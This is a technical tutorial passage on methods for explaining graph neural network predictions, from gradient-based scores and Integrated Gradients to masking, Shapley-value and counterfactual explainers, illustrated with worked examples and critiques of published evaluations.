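Saliency uses sensitivity as the score. A node usually has several features, so its gradient is a list with one derivative per feature, and the explainer has to reduce the list to a single number. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, describe taking the entry with the largest magnitude. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace negative entries with zero and take the length of what remains:

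$$S_{\mathrm{sal}}(n) = \left\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_n}\right) \right\rVert$$

Here $y^c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before it becomes a probability. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and adds up the products:

$$S_{\mathrm{ig}}(n) = \sum_k x_{n,k}\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{n,k}}$$

We can see how much the reduction matters by giving each node in the voting network three features instead of one: $(1,0,0)$ for red, $(0,1,0)$ for blue and $(0,0,1)$ for grey. The network weights them by $+1$, $-1$ and $0$, so its predictions are the same as before. The gradient is now $(1,-1,0)$ at every neighbour, whatever its colour, so no summary of the gradient alone can distinguish the colours.

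| Score | Red | Blue | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient entry, by magnitude | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of gradient entries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Absolute value of input times gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only input times gradient recovers the votes. Its absolute value shows which nodes voted but not which way. For the target with three red neighbours and one blue, all four would appear to support the prediction "red" equally, although the blue one counted against it. Averaging over many graphs makes this worse. If a gene pushes the output up in half the samples and down in the other half, its average absolute score is large and its signed average is near zero, and neither average alone is enough to identify the pattern.

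Keeping the sign also loses information. If one of an atom's features adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, the atom's signed score is zero, the same as for an atom whose features have no effect on the output.

One can also take the gradient with respect to edge weights. The edge from neighbour $u$ has weight $\omega_u$, which is 1 in the original graph. With the single-number colours, the output is $\sum_u \omega_u x_u$ and its derivative with respect to $\omega_u$ is $x_u$, so red, blue and grey edges get $+1$, $-1$ and 0. He and Mishne confirmed this with a trained network on graphs of 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. When they added green as a third colour, edges from the other colours no longer got negative scores in the explanation of a "red" prediction. With three classes, the model can count the evidence for each colour separately instead of counting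 blue against red. A blue edge then affects only the score for "blue", so an explanation of the score for "red" alone will miss it.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, scores nodes by their representations inside the network instead of their input features. Pope's group brought it to graphs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Choose a layer, and write $F_{k,n}$ for entry $k$ of node $n$'s representation there. Grad-CAM averages the derivative for each entry over all $N$ nodes and uses the averages as weights:

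$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{k,n}}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{cam}}(n) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k F_{k,n} \right)$$

This takes one forward pass and a backward pass that can stop at the chosen layer.

Pope and colleagues used models with three graph-convolution layers, a mean readout and a linear classifier. At the last layer of such a model, $\alpha_k$ is the classifier's weight for entry $k$, up to a constant factor. Before the ReLU, the scores therefore divide the class score, apart from any constant term, exactly among the nodes' final representations. But after three layers, an atom's representation contains information from all atoms within three bonds, so a carbon atom can score highly because of the nitrogen next to it.

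Using an earlier layer reduces the mixing but creates another problem, because averaging the derivatives over nodes discards information about which nodes the model was sensitive to. If the formula were applied to the input of the voting network, the average derivative would be positive, so every red node would get the same positive score, even those too far away to affect the target. Longa and colleagues give a version that avoids this by using each node's own derivative.

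The final ReLU removes all evidence against the class. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024) omits this ReLU when predicting whether molecules are biologically active. The method sums each atom's scores from layers 1, 3 and 7, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and keeps atoms above 0.7. After the rescaling, however, zero no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

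On three molecular datasets, Pope and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's explanations for the two classes differed more than any other method's. A gradient method did best on fidelity, measured as the loss of accuracy after hiding every atom that scored above 0.01, but its explanations for the two classes were much alike. The formulas probably explain part of this difference. In a two-class model, the weights for one class tend to be roughly opposite to those for the other, so Grad-CAM's ReLU assigns each atom to one class. Saliency applies its ReLU to separate derivatives, and most atoms have some positive derivatives for either class. The fidelity test also favours methods that highlight many atoms, since hiding more of a molecule tends to lower accuracy more.

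### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

All of these methods use the slope at the actual input, so they miss contributions where the output has gone flat, as it does in the capped voting network. The flat function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* is a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there, so at $x = 2$ saliency and input times gradient both give the input a score of 0.

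Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{n,k} = (x_{n,k} - x'_{n,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{n,k}}\, dt$$

Summing over the features $k$ gives the score of node $n$. In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

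The voting network with its output capped at 1 works the same way. As the colours fade in from grey, the total rises from 0 to 2 and reaches the cap halfway. Each red neighbour gets $+1/2$, the blue one $-1/2$ and the grey ones 0. These scores add up to the capped output of 1. In the uncapped network the slope never changes, so Integrated Gradients gives the same $+1$, $-1$ and 0 as input times gradient.

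The explainer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each of which needs its own backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total attribution within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The total is easy to check because it should equal the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

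The paper also gives an example from chemistry in which the scores exposed a fault in a model. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the architecture didn't fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond always contributed equally.

### Three axioms

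It is hard to tell from a strange-looking explanation whether the model or the explainer is at fault. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* therefore starts from properties that any explainer should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
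- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however they are built.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature changes, its score must account for the whole difference in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Without it, a score of 0.4 can only be compared with other scores.

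The paper's example for implementation invariance has two networks with the inputs $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks compute the same function, and both output 1 here. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of $-0.5$ in both networks. Input times gradient also gives the same scores in both, 3 and $-1$, but they add up to 2 instead of the output of 1.

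Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's value backwards through the network, splitting each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In $f$, the last unit receives 3 from $x_1$ and $-1$ from $x_2$, so LRP splits the output of 1 into 1.5 and $-0.5$. In $g$, the first ReLU has already subtracted the 1, so the contributions are 2 and $-1$, which become the scores. LRP scores therefore depend on where the network subtracts the 1.

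| Method | Sensitivity | Completeness | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | No | No | Yes |
| Input times gradient | No | Only in special cases | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Not always | Not always | No |

The special cases for input times gradient include linear networks and ReLU networks without constant terms, when the baseline is zero. Grad-CAM fails the last test because it reads a hidden layer, and two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers. LRP can fail the first two tests because of constant terms. In $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU outputs zero and the whole output comes from the constant 1, so the usual rules pass no relevance back to $x$.

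Integrated Gradients integrates the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, but any other path gives a different method that also satisfies all three axioms. Only these path methods satisfy those axioms and two more. The first requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of each model's scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) describes the second, often called "dummy", which requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the output. Among path methods, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that have interchangeable roles and equal values.

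### The baseline and the path

The axioms don't specify a baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends one that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. The usual baseline for a GNN sets every node's features to zero, but this isn't the same as removing the nodes.

Zero can be an ordinary feature value, as in the voting network, where it means the colour grey. If the features instead mark an atom's element with a single 1, an atom with all zeros represents no element, and no such atom appears in the training data.

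The node also stays in the graph, where it still counts towards its neighbours' degrees and passes on messages. Suppose the voting network takes the mean of the target's neighbours instead of the sum. The target's output is $2/6$, or 0.33. Deleting one grey neighbour would raise it to $2/5$, or 0.40, so the grey neighbour lowers the output by adding to the number of neighbours in the mean. Integrated Gradients gives this neighbour a score of 0 because its features are already at the baseline. That score is correct for the features but leaves out the effect of the node's presence.

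Some chemistry models avoid part of this problem. The model in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* stores bond type as a feature of each pair of atoms, so a zero baseline erases the bonds too. In one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs contributed −3%. Most GNNs store edges separately from features, so a zero baseline leaves every edge in place.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common baselines, including the average input and samples from the training data. For a molecule, an average atom is a blend of elements that doesn't exist. If the baseline is a sampled atom, the score explains why the model predicted toxicity with nitrogen in that position instead of, for example, carbon. That may be a better comparison than one with zeros, but it still doesn't show the effect of removing the atom. Sarpong and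 Commey conclude that an explanation only has meaning relative to choices like these, and that researchers should report those choices along with the scores.

Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. If $x_1$ changes first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets all the credit; the reverse order gives it all to $x_1$. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where $x_1$ is always the smaller input after the baseline, so it also gives all the credit to $x_1$. Shapley values average over both orders and give each input 1/2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference between the Integrated Gradients and Shapley results somewhat subjective.

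A less obvious problem is that the straight line runs through inputs that can't occur. Suppose two nodes each have one feature that is either 0 or 1, and the model computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 4\,x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2$$

When $x_1$ is 0 or 1, the output equals $x_1$ whatever the value of $x_2$, so the second node never changes the output for any graph that can exist. But Integrated Gradients follows a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ through points such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, where $x_2$ does affect the output, and it gives the second node a score of 2/3 and the first only 1/3. This breaks none of the axioms, since the formula does depend on $x_2$ at values between 0 and 1. The same can happen in a trained GNN, because the training data contain no half-nitrogen atoms and so do little to restrict how the model responds to them.

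### Scoring walks

Saliency, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients assign a feature's importance to the node where it entered the network. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) argue that such a score may reflect only a node's importance in the first layer and can't show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections. Their method, GNN-LRP, instead scores whole walks, written here from source to target as $W = (j_0, j_1, \dots, j_L)$.

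The simplest version takes the Jacobian's sum over walks and multiplies each term by the features of the starting node:

$$R_W = \left[ \prod_{l=L}^{1} \frac{\partial h_{j_l}^{(l)}}{\partial h_{j_{l-1}}^{(l-1)}} \right] x_{j_0}$$

(For a graph prediction, one more factor accounts for the readout.) This is input times gradient, split up by route. GNN-LRP replaces each step with an LRP step. In a GCN, the relevance $R_k$ that has reached unit $k$ of node $K$ passes back to unit $j$ of a neighbour $J$ as

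$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, \hat w_{j'k}}\; R_k, \qquad \hat w = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

where $\lambda_{JK}$ is the edge weight and the sum covers all of $K$'s neighbours and $K$ itself. The explainer adds up the results over the units of $K$ and continues to the next layer down. Setting $\gamma$ above zero gives positive weights more influence, which makes the scores less noisy in deep networks. With $\gamma = 0$ and no constant terms, the rule gives the same scores as the simple version.

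In the two-layer voting network, each of the 61 votes that reach the target through the hub is one walk, scored by the colour of the node where it starts. Adding up the scores by starting node gives the hub 0, as input times gradient would, while adding them up by middle node gives it the entire output. The same walks therefore give the hub's score both as a source and as a route. Each sum has to group the walks by a single layer, because a walk touches several nodes and would otherwise count more than once.

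Walk scores also violate implementation invariance because they are based on LRP, but this is less of a defect here. Two GNNs can compute the same function while sending information along different routes, and an explainer that had to give both the same scores could not describe those routes.

Schnake and colleagues compared explainers by adding nodes in an order meant to raise the output quickly and by removing nodes in an order meant to leave it unchanged. GNN-LRP did best, or tied with its own simple version, in all seven removal tests and six of the seven addition tests. GNNExplainer did best in the remaining addition test, on sentiment in sentences. The comparison somewhat favours methods that score walks, because deleting a node cuts every walk through it and node scores cannot represent that. GNN-LRP predicts the output of a partial graph by adding up only the walks that fit inside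 it.

### Finding the most relevant walk

The drawback is cost. GNN-LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per walk, and the number of walks can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, put the time to score every walk in a graph of 1,000 nodes with four layers at more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years. (The estimate seems to include sequences of nodes with no edges between them. The walks that follow edges are far fewer in a sparse graph.)

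Usually only the top few walks matter, and they can be found without scoring the rest. If each step's score were a single positive number, one could work back through the layers and keep only the best continuation at each node, as route planners do. But each step in a GNN is a matrix, and the best continuation at a node can depend on which units the rest of the walk uses. Xiong and colleagues use an approximation, AMP-ave, that ignores differences between the units in the layer below when choosing each step. AMP-ave took 0.14 seconds to find the top walk in the 1,000-node graph.

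They tested it on simulated epidemics, with a GNN that predicted whether each person would be infected after four steps. The five highest-scoring walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time. In an example with three possible chains, the top three walks were those chains, while the nodes and edges that Integrated Gradients ranked highest did not trace them.

He and Mishne propose a search that keeps more information. It starts at the target and works back towards the input:

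1. At each node in each layer, it considers every edge leading up to the layer above.
2. It multiplies the gradient accumulated along the path so far by the matrix for that edge.
3. It scores the extended path by multiplying the result by the node's actual representation in that layer.
4. It keeps the best path for that node, together with its full accumulated gradient, and moves down a layer.
5. At the input, it picks the node with the highest score and reads off its path.

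The number of matrix multiplications grows only in proportion to the number of layers times the number of nodes and edges.

They tested the search on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, using a four-layer GNN that predicted each node's distance from the nearest infected node with perfect accuracy. For targets with a single shortest infection path, the search returned that path 99.07% of the time, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. Both methods took about eight seconds.

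He and Mishne call their search exact. The search is exact for a linear network with sum aggregation, where all paths from a node up to the target accumulate the same gradient, but it may not be when ReLUs make those gradients differ. Suppose two sources contribute $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$ to a node's representation, and two paths lead up from that node with accumulated gradients $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$. The search compares the paths on the full representation $(3,2)$, where the first scores 5 and the second 4, so it keeps the first. But the best single walk along the first path scores 3, while the best along the discarded path scores 4.

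The 99.07% measures agreement with the infection path, not with the highest-scoring walk, so it doesn't settle the matter. Each node has about four incoming edges, which gives each target only a few hundred four-step walks, so scoring them all would have been a practical check. The comparison also used LRP with $\gamma = 0$, where Xiong and colleagues had already found AMP-ave inaccurate. They report good accuracy from $\gamma = 0.2$ upwards, so the gap between the two searches may be smaller at the settings they recommend.

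## Node scores from removing or masking parts of the graph

Perturbation methods remove or weaken part of the graph, run the trained model again and score the part by how much the output changes. Gradients describe how the output responds to small changes in a node's features. Perturbation methods make larger changes, so they can reveal contributions that gradients miss where the output is locally flat. They can also reveal a node's role in passing information between other nodes. But the scores depend on which other parts are missing at the time and on how the method removes or weakens a part.

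### Occlusion

Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, removes one node at a time:

$$S_{\mathrm{occ}}(n) = f(G) - f(G \setminus n)$$

Here $G \setminus n$ is the graph without node $n$. The method needs one run of the model per node, plus one for the intact graph. The same formula works for edges.

In the one-layer voting network, the target has three red neighbours, one blue and two grey, and the output is 2. Deleting a red neighbour lowers the output to 1, deleting the blue one raises it to 3, and deleting a grey one changes nothing. The scores are therefore $+1$, $-1$ and 0, the same as the exact contributions.

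This agreement no longer holds when nodes can substitute for each other. If the network caps its output at 1, deleting one red neighbour leaves a total of 1, so the output doesn't change. Deleting the blue one raises the total to 3, but the output stays at 1. Every neighbour therefore scores 0, although deleting two red neighbours together would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a chemist who deletes one atom at a time could miss a toxic group that occurs twice in a molecule.

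Occlusion can also count the same vote twice. In the two-layer voting network, deleting one of the 61 nodes behind the hub removes that node's vote, and deleting the hub removes all 61. The scores of the hub and the 61 nodes add up to twice the output, so they can't be read as each node's share of it.

### What "removed" can mean

Suppose a target node averages messages from four neighbours, each with the value 1, so the output is 1. Setting one neighbour's feature to zero lowers the output to $(1+1+1+0)/4 = 0.75$, which gives that neighbour a score of 0.25. Deleting the neighbour leaves the output at $3/3 = 1$, which gives it a score of 0. Both scores are valid, because the neighbour supplied a quarter of the average and the average would have been the same without it.

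Constant terms, usually called biases, make the possibilities differ further. If every neighbour adds 0.5 to its message regardless of its feature, a neighbour with a zeroed feature still sends 0.5, so zeroing the feature is no longer the same as zeroing the message.

| Operation on one of four neighbours | Output, no constant | Output, constant of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| Set its feature to zero | 0.75 | 1.25 |
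| Set its message to zero, still divide by four | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Delete it, divide by three | 1 | 1.5 |

In a GCN, the constant usually comes after the averaging, so this difference appears from the second layer on. By then the node with zeroed features has also received its neighbours' messages and passes them on as before, so zeroing removes the node's own information but not the paths that run through it.

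In a GCN, deleting a node also changes the weights of the remaining messages, much as it does with mean aggregation. In the GCN version of the voting network, with a grey target, deleting an ordinary grey neighbour reduces the target's degree from 6 to 5 and raises the output from 0.53 to 0.58. The neighbour therefore gets a score of about −0.04, although it contributes no vote. An explainer that sets the edge's weight to zero but keeps the old degrees would give it a score of 0.

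A method can also replace what it removes. According to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the explainer GraphMask replaces each dropped message with a learned vector so that the graph's structure stays intact. The score then measures how much the actual message matters compared with the learned vector.

### GNNExplainer

Occlusion tests one part at a time, while GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges that together preserve the prediction. Ying and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, whose mutual information with the predicted label $Y$ is highest. This means maximising

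$$H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S, X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the trained model doesn't change, so the aim is to make the model as certain as possible when it sees only the subgraph.

Optimising for certainty alone could make the model certain of the wrong label. Suppose the voting network turns its output $s$ into a probability of red, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The probability is 0.73 with only one red neighbour and 0.27 with only the blue one, so the entropy is the same in both cases. The version that Ying and colleagues optimise uses cross-entropy instead, which is low only when the model gives high probability to the label being explained.

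Trying every subgraph is impossible for all but the smallest graphs, since $m$ edges allow $2^m$ subgraphs. GNNExplainer therefore lets edges be partly present:

1. It gives each edge in the receptive field a trainable number $M_{ij}$, which a sigmoid function turns into a mask weight $\sigma(M_{ij})$ between 0 and 1.
2. It runs the GNN with each edge multiplied by its weight.
3. It computes a loss from the prediction and the mask.
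4. It adjusts the numbers $M_{ij}$ by gradient descent, keeping the GNN's own weights fixed, and returns to step 2.
5. After many rounds, it drops the edges with low weights and returns the rest.

With the two penalties that Ying and colleagues describe, one can write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = -\log P\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j} \sigma(M_{ij}) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} H\big(\sigma(M_{ij})\big)$$

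where $A$ is the table of edges and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first penalty keeps the explanation small. The second is the entropy of each weight, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes edges to be either in or out. The derivation also assumes that the loss is convex, which Ying and colleagues admit is false for neural networks. They rely instead on the finding that gradient descent often reaches a good solution anyway.

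In the voting network, with a size penalty of 0.1 per edge, gradient descent lowers the mask values of the blue edge, which reduces the probability of red, and of the grey edges, which only add to the size. Adding a second red edge lowers the cross-entropy by 0.19, which is more than the penalty, but adding a third lowers it by only 0.08. With a strong entropy penalty, the best mask therefore keeps two red edges and drops the third, although all three contributed equally. The three red edges are interchangeable in the model, so the random starting values determine which two red neighbours score 1 and which one scores 0.

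A low mask weight can thus mean that the neighbour opposed the prediction, had no effect on it or was redundant. Occlusion in the uncapped network correctly distinguishes all of these neighbours, but it can't find a sufficient set.

GNNExplainer also learns a mask over features. It removes a feature by replacing its value with one drawn at random from that feature's values in the data, because zero may itself be informative. A feature value $x$ with mask weight $F$ becomes $Z + (x - Z)F$, where $Z$ is the random draw, so the replacement is complete at $F = 0$. Ying and colleagues sample $Z$ repeatedly to average out the effect of any particular draw.

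The GNNExplainer paper tested its edge masks on graphs with planted motifs, such as 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. When the motif's edges were counted as the correct explanation, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than gradients and attention weights.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to train a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network, PGExplainer, to produce masks for many predictions. Its inputs are the GNN's final representations $z_i$ and $z_j$ of an edge's two ends. To explain a prediction at node $v$, it also uses that node's representation:

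$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j; z_v]\big)$$

MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, and the brackets mean that the lists are joined end to end. For graph classification, PGExplainer leaves out $z_v$.

During training, it turns each score into a random edge weight:

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

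A high $\omega_{ij}$ makes a weight near 1 more likely. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, almost every weight becomes 0 or 1, while at higher temperatures the weights vary smoothly enough for gradient descent. The GNN then predicts using the sampled weights, and the explainer learns to keep that prediction close to the original, again with penalties on size and entropy.

Once trained, PGExplainer scores every edge in a new graph in one pass. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer, and up to 24.7% better agreement with the marked motifs in graph classification.

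Because PGExplainer scores every edge with the same network, two edges whose ends have identical final representations must get the same score in a given explanation, even if one makes the other redundant. So in the voting network, PGExplainer couldn't arbitrarily drop one of three identical red neighbours. But the shared network can also give an edge a high score because similar edges mattered in other graphs, rather than because it mattered in this one. As with Grad-CAM at the last layer, part of an edge's score may come from nodes several steps away.

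### Shapley values and SubgraphX

Occlusion missed the red neighbours in the capped network because it removed each one while all the others were still present. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging a node's effect over every possible set of other nodes. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, use them to score whole subgraphs in a method called SubgraphX. The players are the subgraph $G_i$, treated as one unit, and each node outside it. If $P$ is the set of players, the score is

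$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\Big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\Big]$$

The coalition $S$ is the set of other players that are present, and the term in square brackets is what $G_i$ adds to it. The weights average this contribution over random orders in which the players join one by one. If the subgraph has only one node, the result is an ordinary node score.

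In the capped voting network, the blue neighbour lowers the output by 1 if at most one red neighbour has joined before it, and otherwise leaves the output unchanged. The number of red neighbours before it is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its score is $-1/2$. The scores must add up to the output of 1, which leaves $1/2$ for each red neighbour. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores, though the two methods can differ in other networks.

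The main problem is the amount of computation. An atom in a 25-atom molecule has 24 possible partners, which form about 17 million coalitions. SubgraphX estimates the average from 100 random coalitions and considers only partners within $L$ steps of the subgraph, where $L$ is the number of GNN layers. It finds good subgraphs with Monte Carlo tree search. The search starts from the whole graph, prunes one node at a time and more often explores branches that have scored well.

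Yuan and colleagues timed the explainers on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, GNNExplainer 16.2 seconds and PGExplainer 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. Without sampling, the search took more than 10 hours. With sampling but without the limit on distance, it took 865 seconds. Yuan and colleagues attribute this 11-fold difference to the limit, but the slower version also used 1,000 samples instead of 100, which would account for most of it.

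Removing SubgraphX's explanations from the graph lowered the predicted probability by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer's and 0.18 for PGExplainer's. However, the test favors SubgraphX because it searches for subgraphs whose removal lowers the prediction, while the other two methods search for edges that are enough to preserve it.

SubgraphX also removes nodes in two different ways. The search deletes nodes with their edges and keeps only the largest connected piece. The scoring step sets node features to zero but leaves the edges in place, because GNNs are sensitive to structural changes. In most of the experiments, only the 12 nodes with the lowest degree were candidates for pruning at each step. Well-connected nodes are therefore more likely to remain in the explanation, whether or not the model relies on them. Pruning high-degree nodes first was five times faster but gave slightly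 lower fidelity (0.61 instead of 0.66).

Judgements of the example explanations depend heavily on what the reader expects to see. Both papers use molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, though in collections of different sizes. Luo and colleagues criticise GNNExplainer for highlighting carbon rings, which occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, while Yuan and colleagues credit SubgraphX for highlighting them. The graph neural network in either paper may have relied on the rings, but neither judgement is evidence that it did.

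### Groups of edges

Shapley values divide joint effects among the nodes involved. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead remove several edges at once in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*. In their example of a nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens, removing both bonds together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

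SeeExplainer first divides the graph into clusters called granular balls. It starts from the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the highest degree, where $n$ is the number of nodes, and assigns the remaining nodes by searching outwards from these centres. It then keeps splitting a ball in two as long as the edge-to-node ratios of the two halves add up to more than that of the whole ball. Finally, it removes each ball, and each edge between balls, and records the change in the network's output. It keeps every part whose effect exceeds the average effect of removing a single edge.

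The splitting rule favours some chemical groups over others. A nitro group on its own has 2 edges and 3 nodes, a ratio of 0.67. Splitting off one oxygen gives ratios of 0.5 and 0, which total only 0.5, so the group stays whole. A ring of six carbon atoms has a ratio of 1, but two chains of three have ratios of 0.67 each, which total 1.33, so the rule splits the ring.

SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity in all 20 comparisons across ten datasets and two GNN architectures. Fidelity here combines how much the output drops when the explanation is removed with how well the explanation alone preserves the output. On a small dataset of mutagenic molecules, SeeExplainer scored 64.2 with one of the architectures, while the best competitor scored 41.3.

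Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to joint effects, but it could also come from explanation size. Removing a ball with three edges can easily have a larger effect than removing one edge does on average, even if the edges' effects just add up. The comparison also averaged the other explainers' results over five fixed explanation sizes. SeeExplainer chooses its own size, and its fidelity was identical at all five settings to about nine decimal places, so it seems to have returned the same subgraph each time. A comparison with other explanations of the same size would show how much joint removal helps.

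### The smallest change that flips the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that gives a different prediction. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the fewest edges whose deletion changes a node's label. They multiply the table of edges by a table $P$ of zeros and ones, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dist}}$$

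The first term pushes the model's prediction away from its original label and becomes zero once the label has changed. The second counts the deleted edges. As in GNNExplainer, gradient descent adjusts numbers between 0 and 1, but CF-GNNExplainer rounds them to 0 or 1 before each test, so every edge is either kept or deleted when the GNN runs. It recomputes the node degrees after every deletion and always keeps self-loops, so that the GNN can still use each node's own features. On three sets of graphs with planted motifs, CF-GNNExplainer found a counterfactual for most nodes, deleting fewer than three edges on average, with at least 94% accuracy against the motifs.

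In the voting network, deleting any two of the three red neighbours changes the prediction, so there are three equally small counterfactuals. The explainer returns one of them, and the red neighbour it leaves out matters as much as the two it includes. A counterfactual is therefore better evidence about the nodes it includes than about those it omits.

The smallest change also depends on which edits the method allows. Changing one red neighbour to blue produces a tie, but it takes two new edges to blue nodes elsewhere in the graph to do the same. If a target has only red neighbours, deletions alone cannot give it a blue majority.

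Early counterfactual explainers could only make deletions, which Gouidis (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, attributes to the masking methods they borrowed from. More recent ones allow more kinds of edit. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) can change edges and node features throughout the graph to explain one node's label. *ATEX-CF* (2026) finds edges worth adding by borrowing techniques from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause a wrong prediction. Counterfactual explainers and adversarial attacks search for changes in nearly the same way, and Lucic and colleagues see intent as the main difference between them.

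Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, treat additions and deletions together:

$$A' = A + C^- \circ S^- + C^+ \circ S^+$$

Here $C^-$ has a $-1$ for every existing edge and $C^+$ has a $+1$ for every missing one, while the tables $S^-$ and $S^+$ select which of these changes to make. The same optimisation can preserve, correct or overturn a prediction, depending on the objective. Sun and colleagues describe GNNExplainer as the special case that allows only deletions.

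Explanations chosen to preserve a prediction tend to include too much of the graph, while those chosen because removing them overturns it tend to include too little. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, illustrate this with a molecule that a model labels mutagenic because of its nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. A search for a sufficient subgraph may return the nitrobenzene along with edges from other rings, since these don't harm the prediction. A search for a necessary one may return only three edges, enough to break the structure but too few to identify it. Their method, CF², looks for the smallest subgraph that passes both tests. In the voting network, any two red neighbours would form such a subgraph.

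| Method | Question it answers | What "removed" means |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How much does the output change without this one node? | Deleted or zeroed, depending on the version |
| GNNExplainer | Which few edges are enough to keep this prediction? | Edge weights lowered, features replaced by random values |
| PGExplainer | Which edges does a rule learned from many predictions select as enough? | Edge weights lowered |
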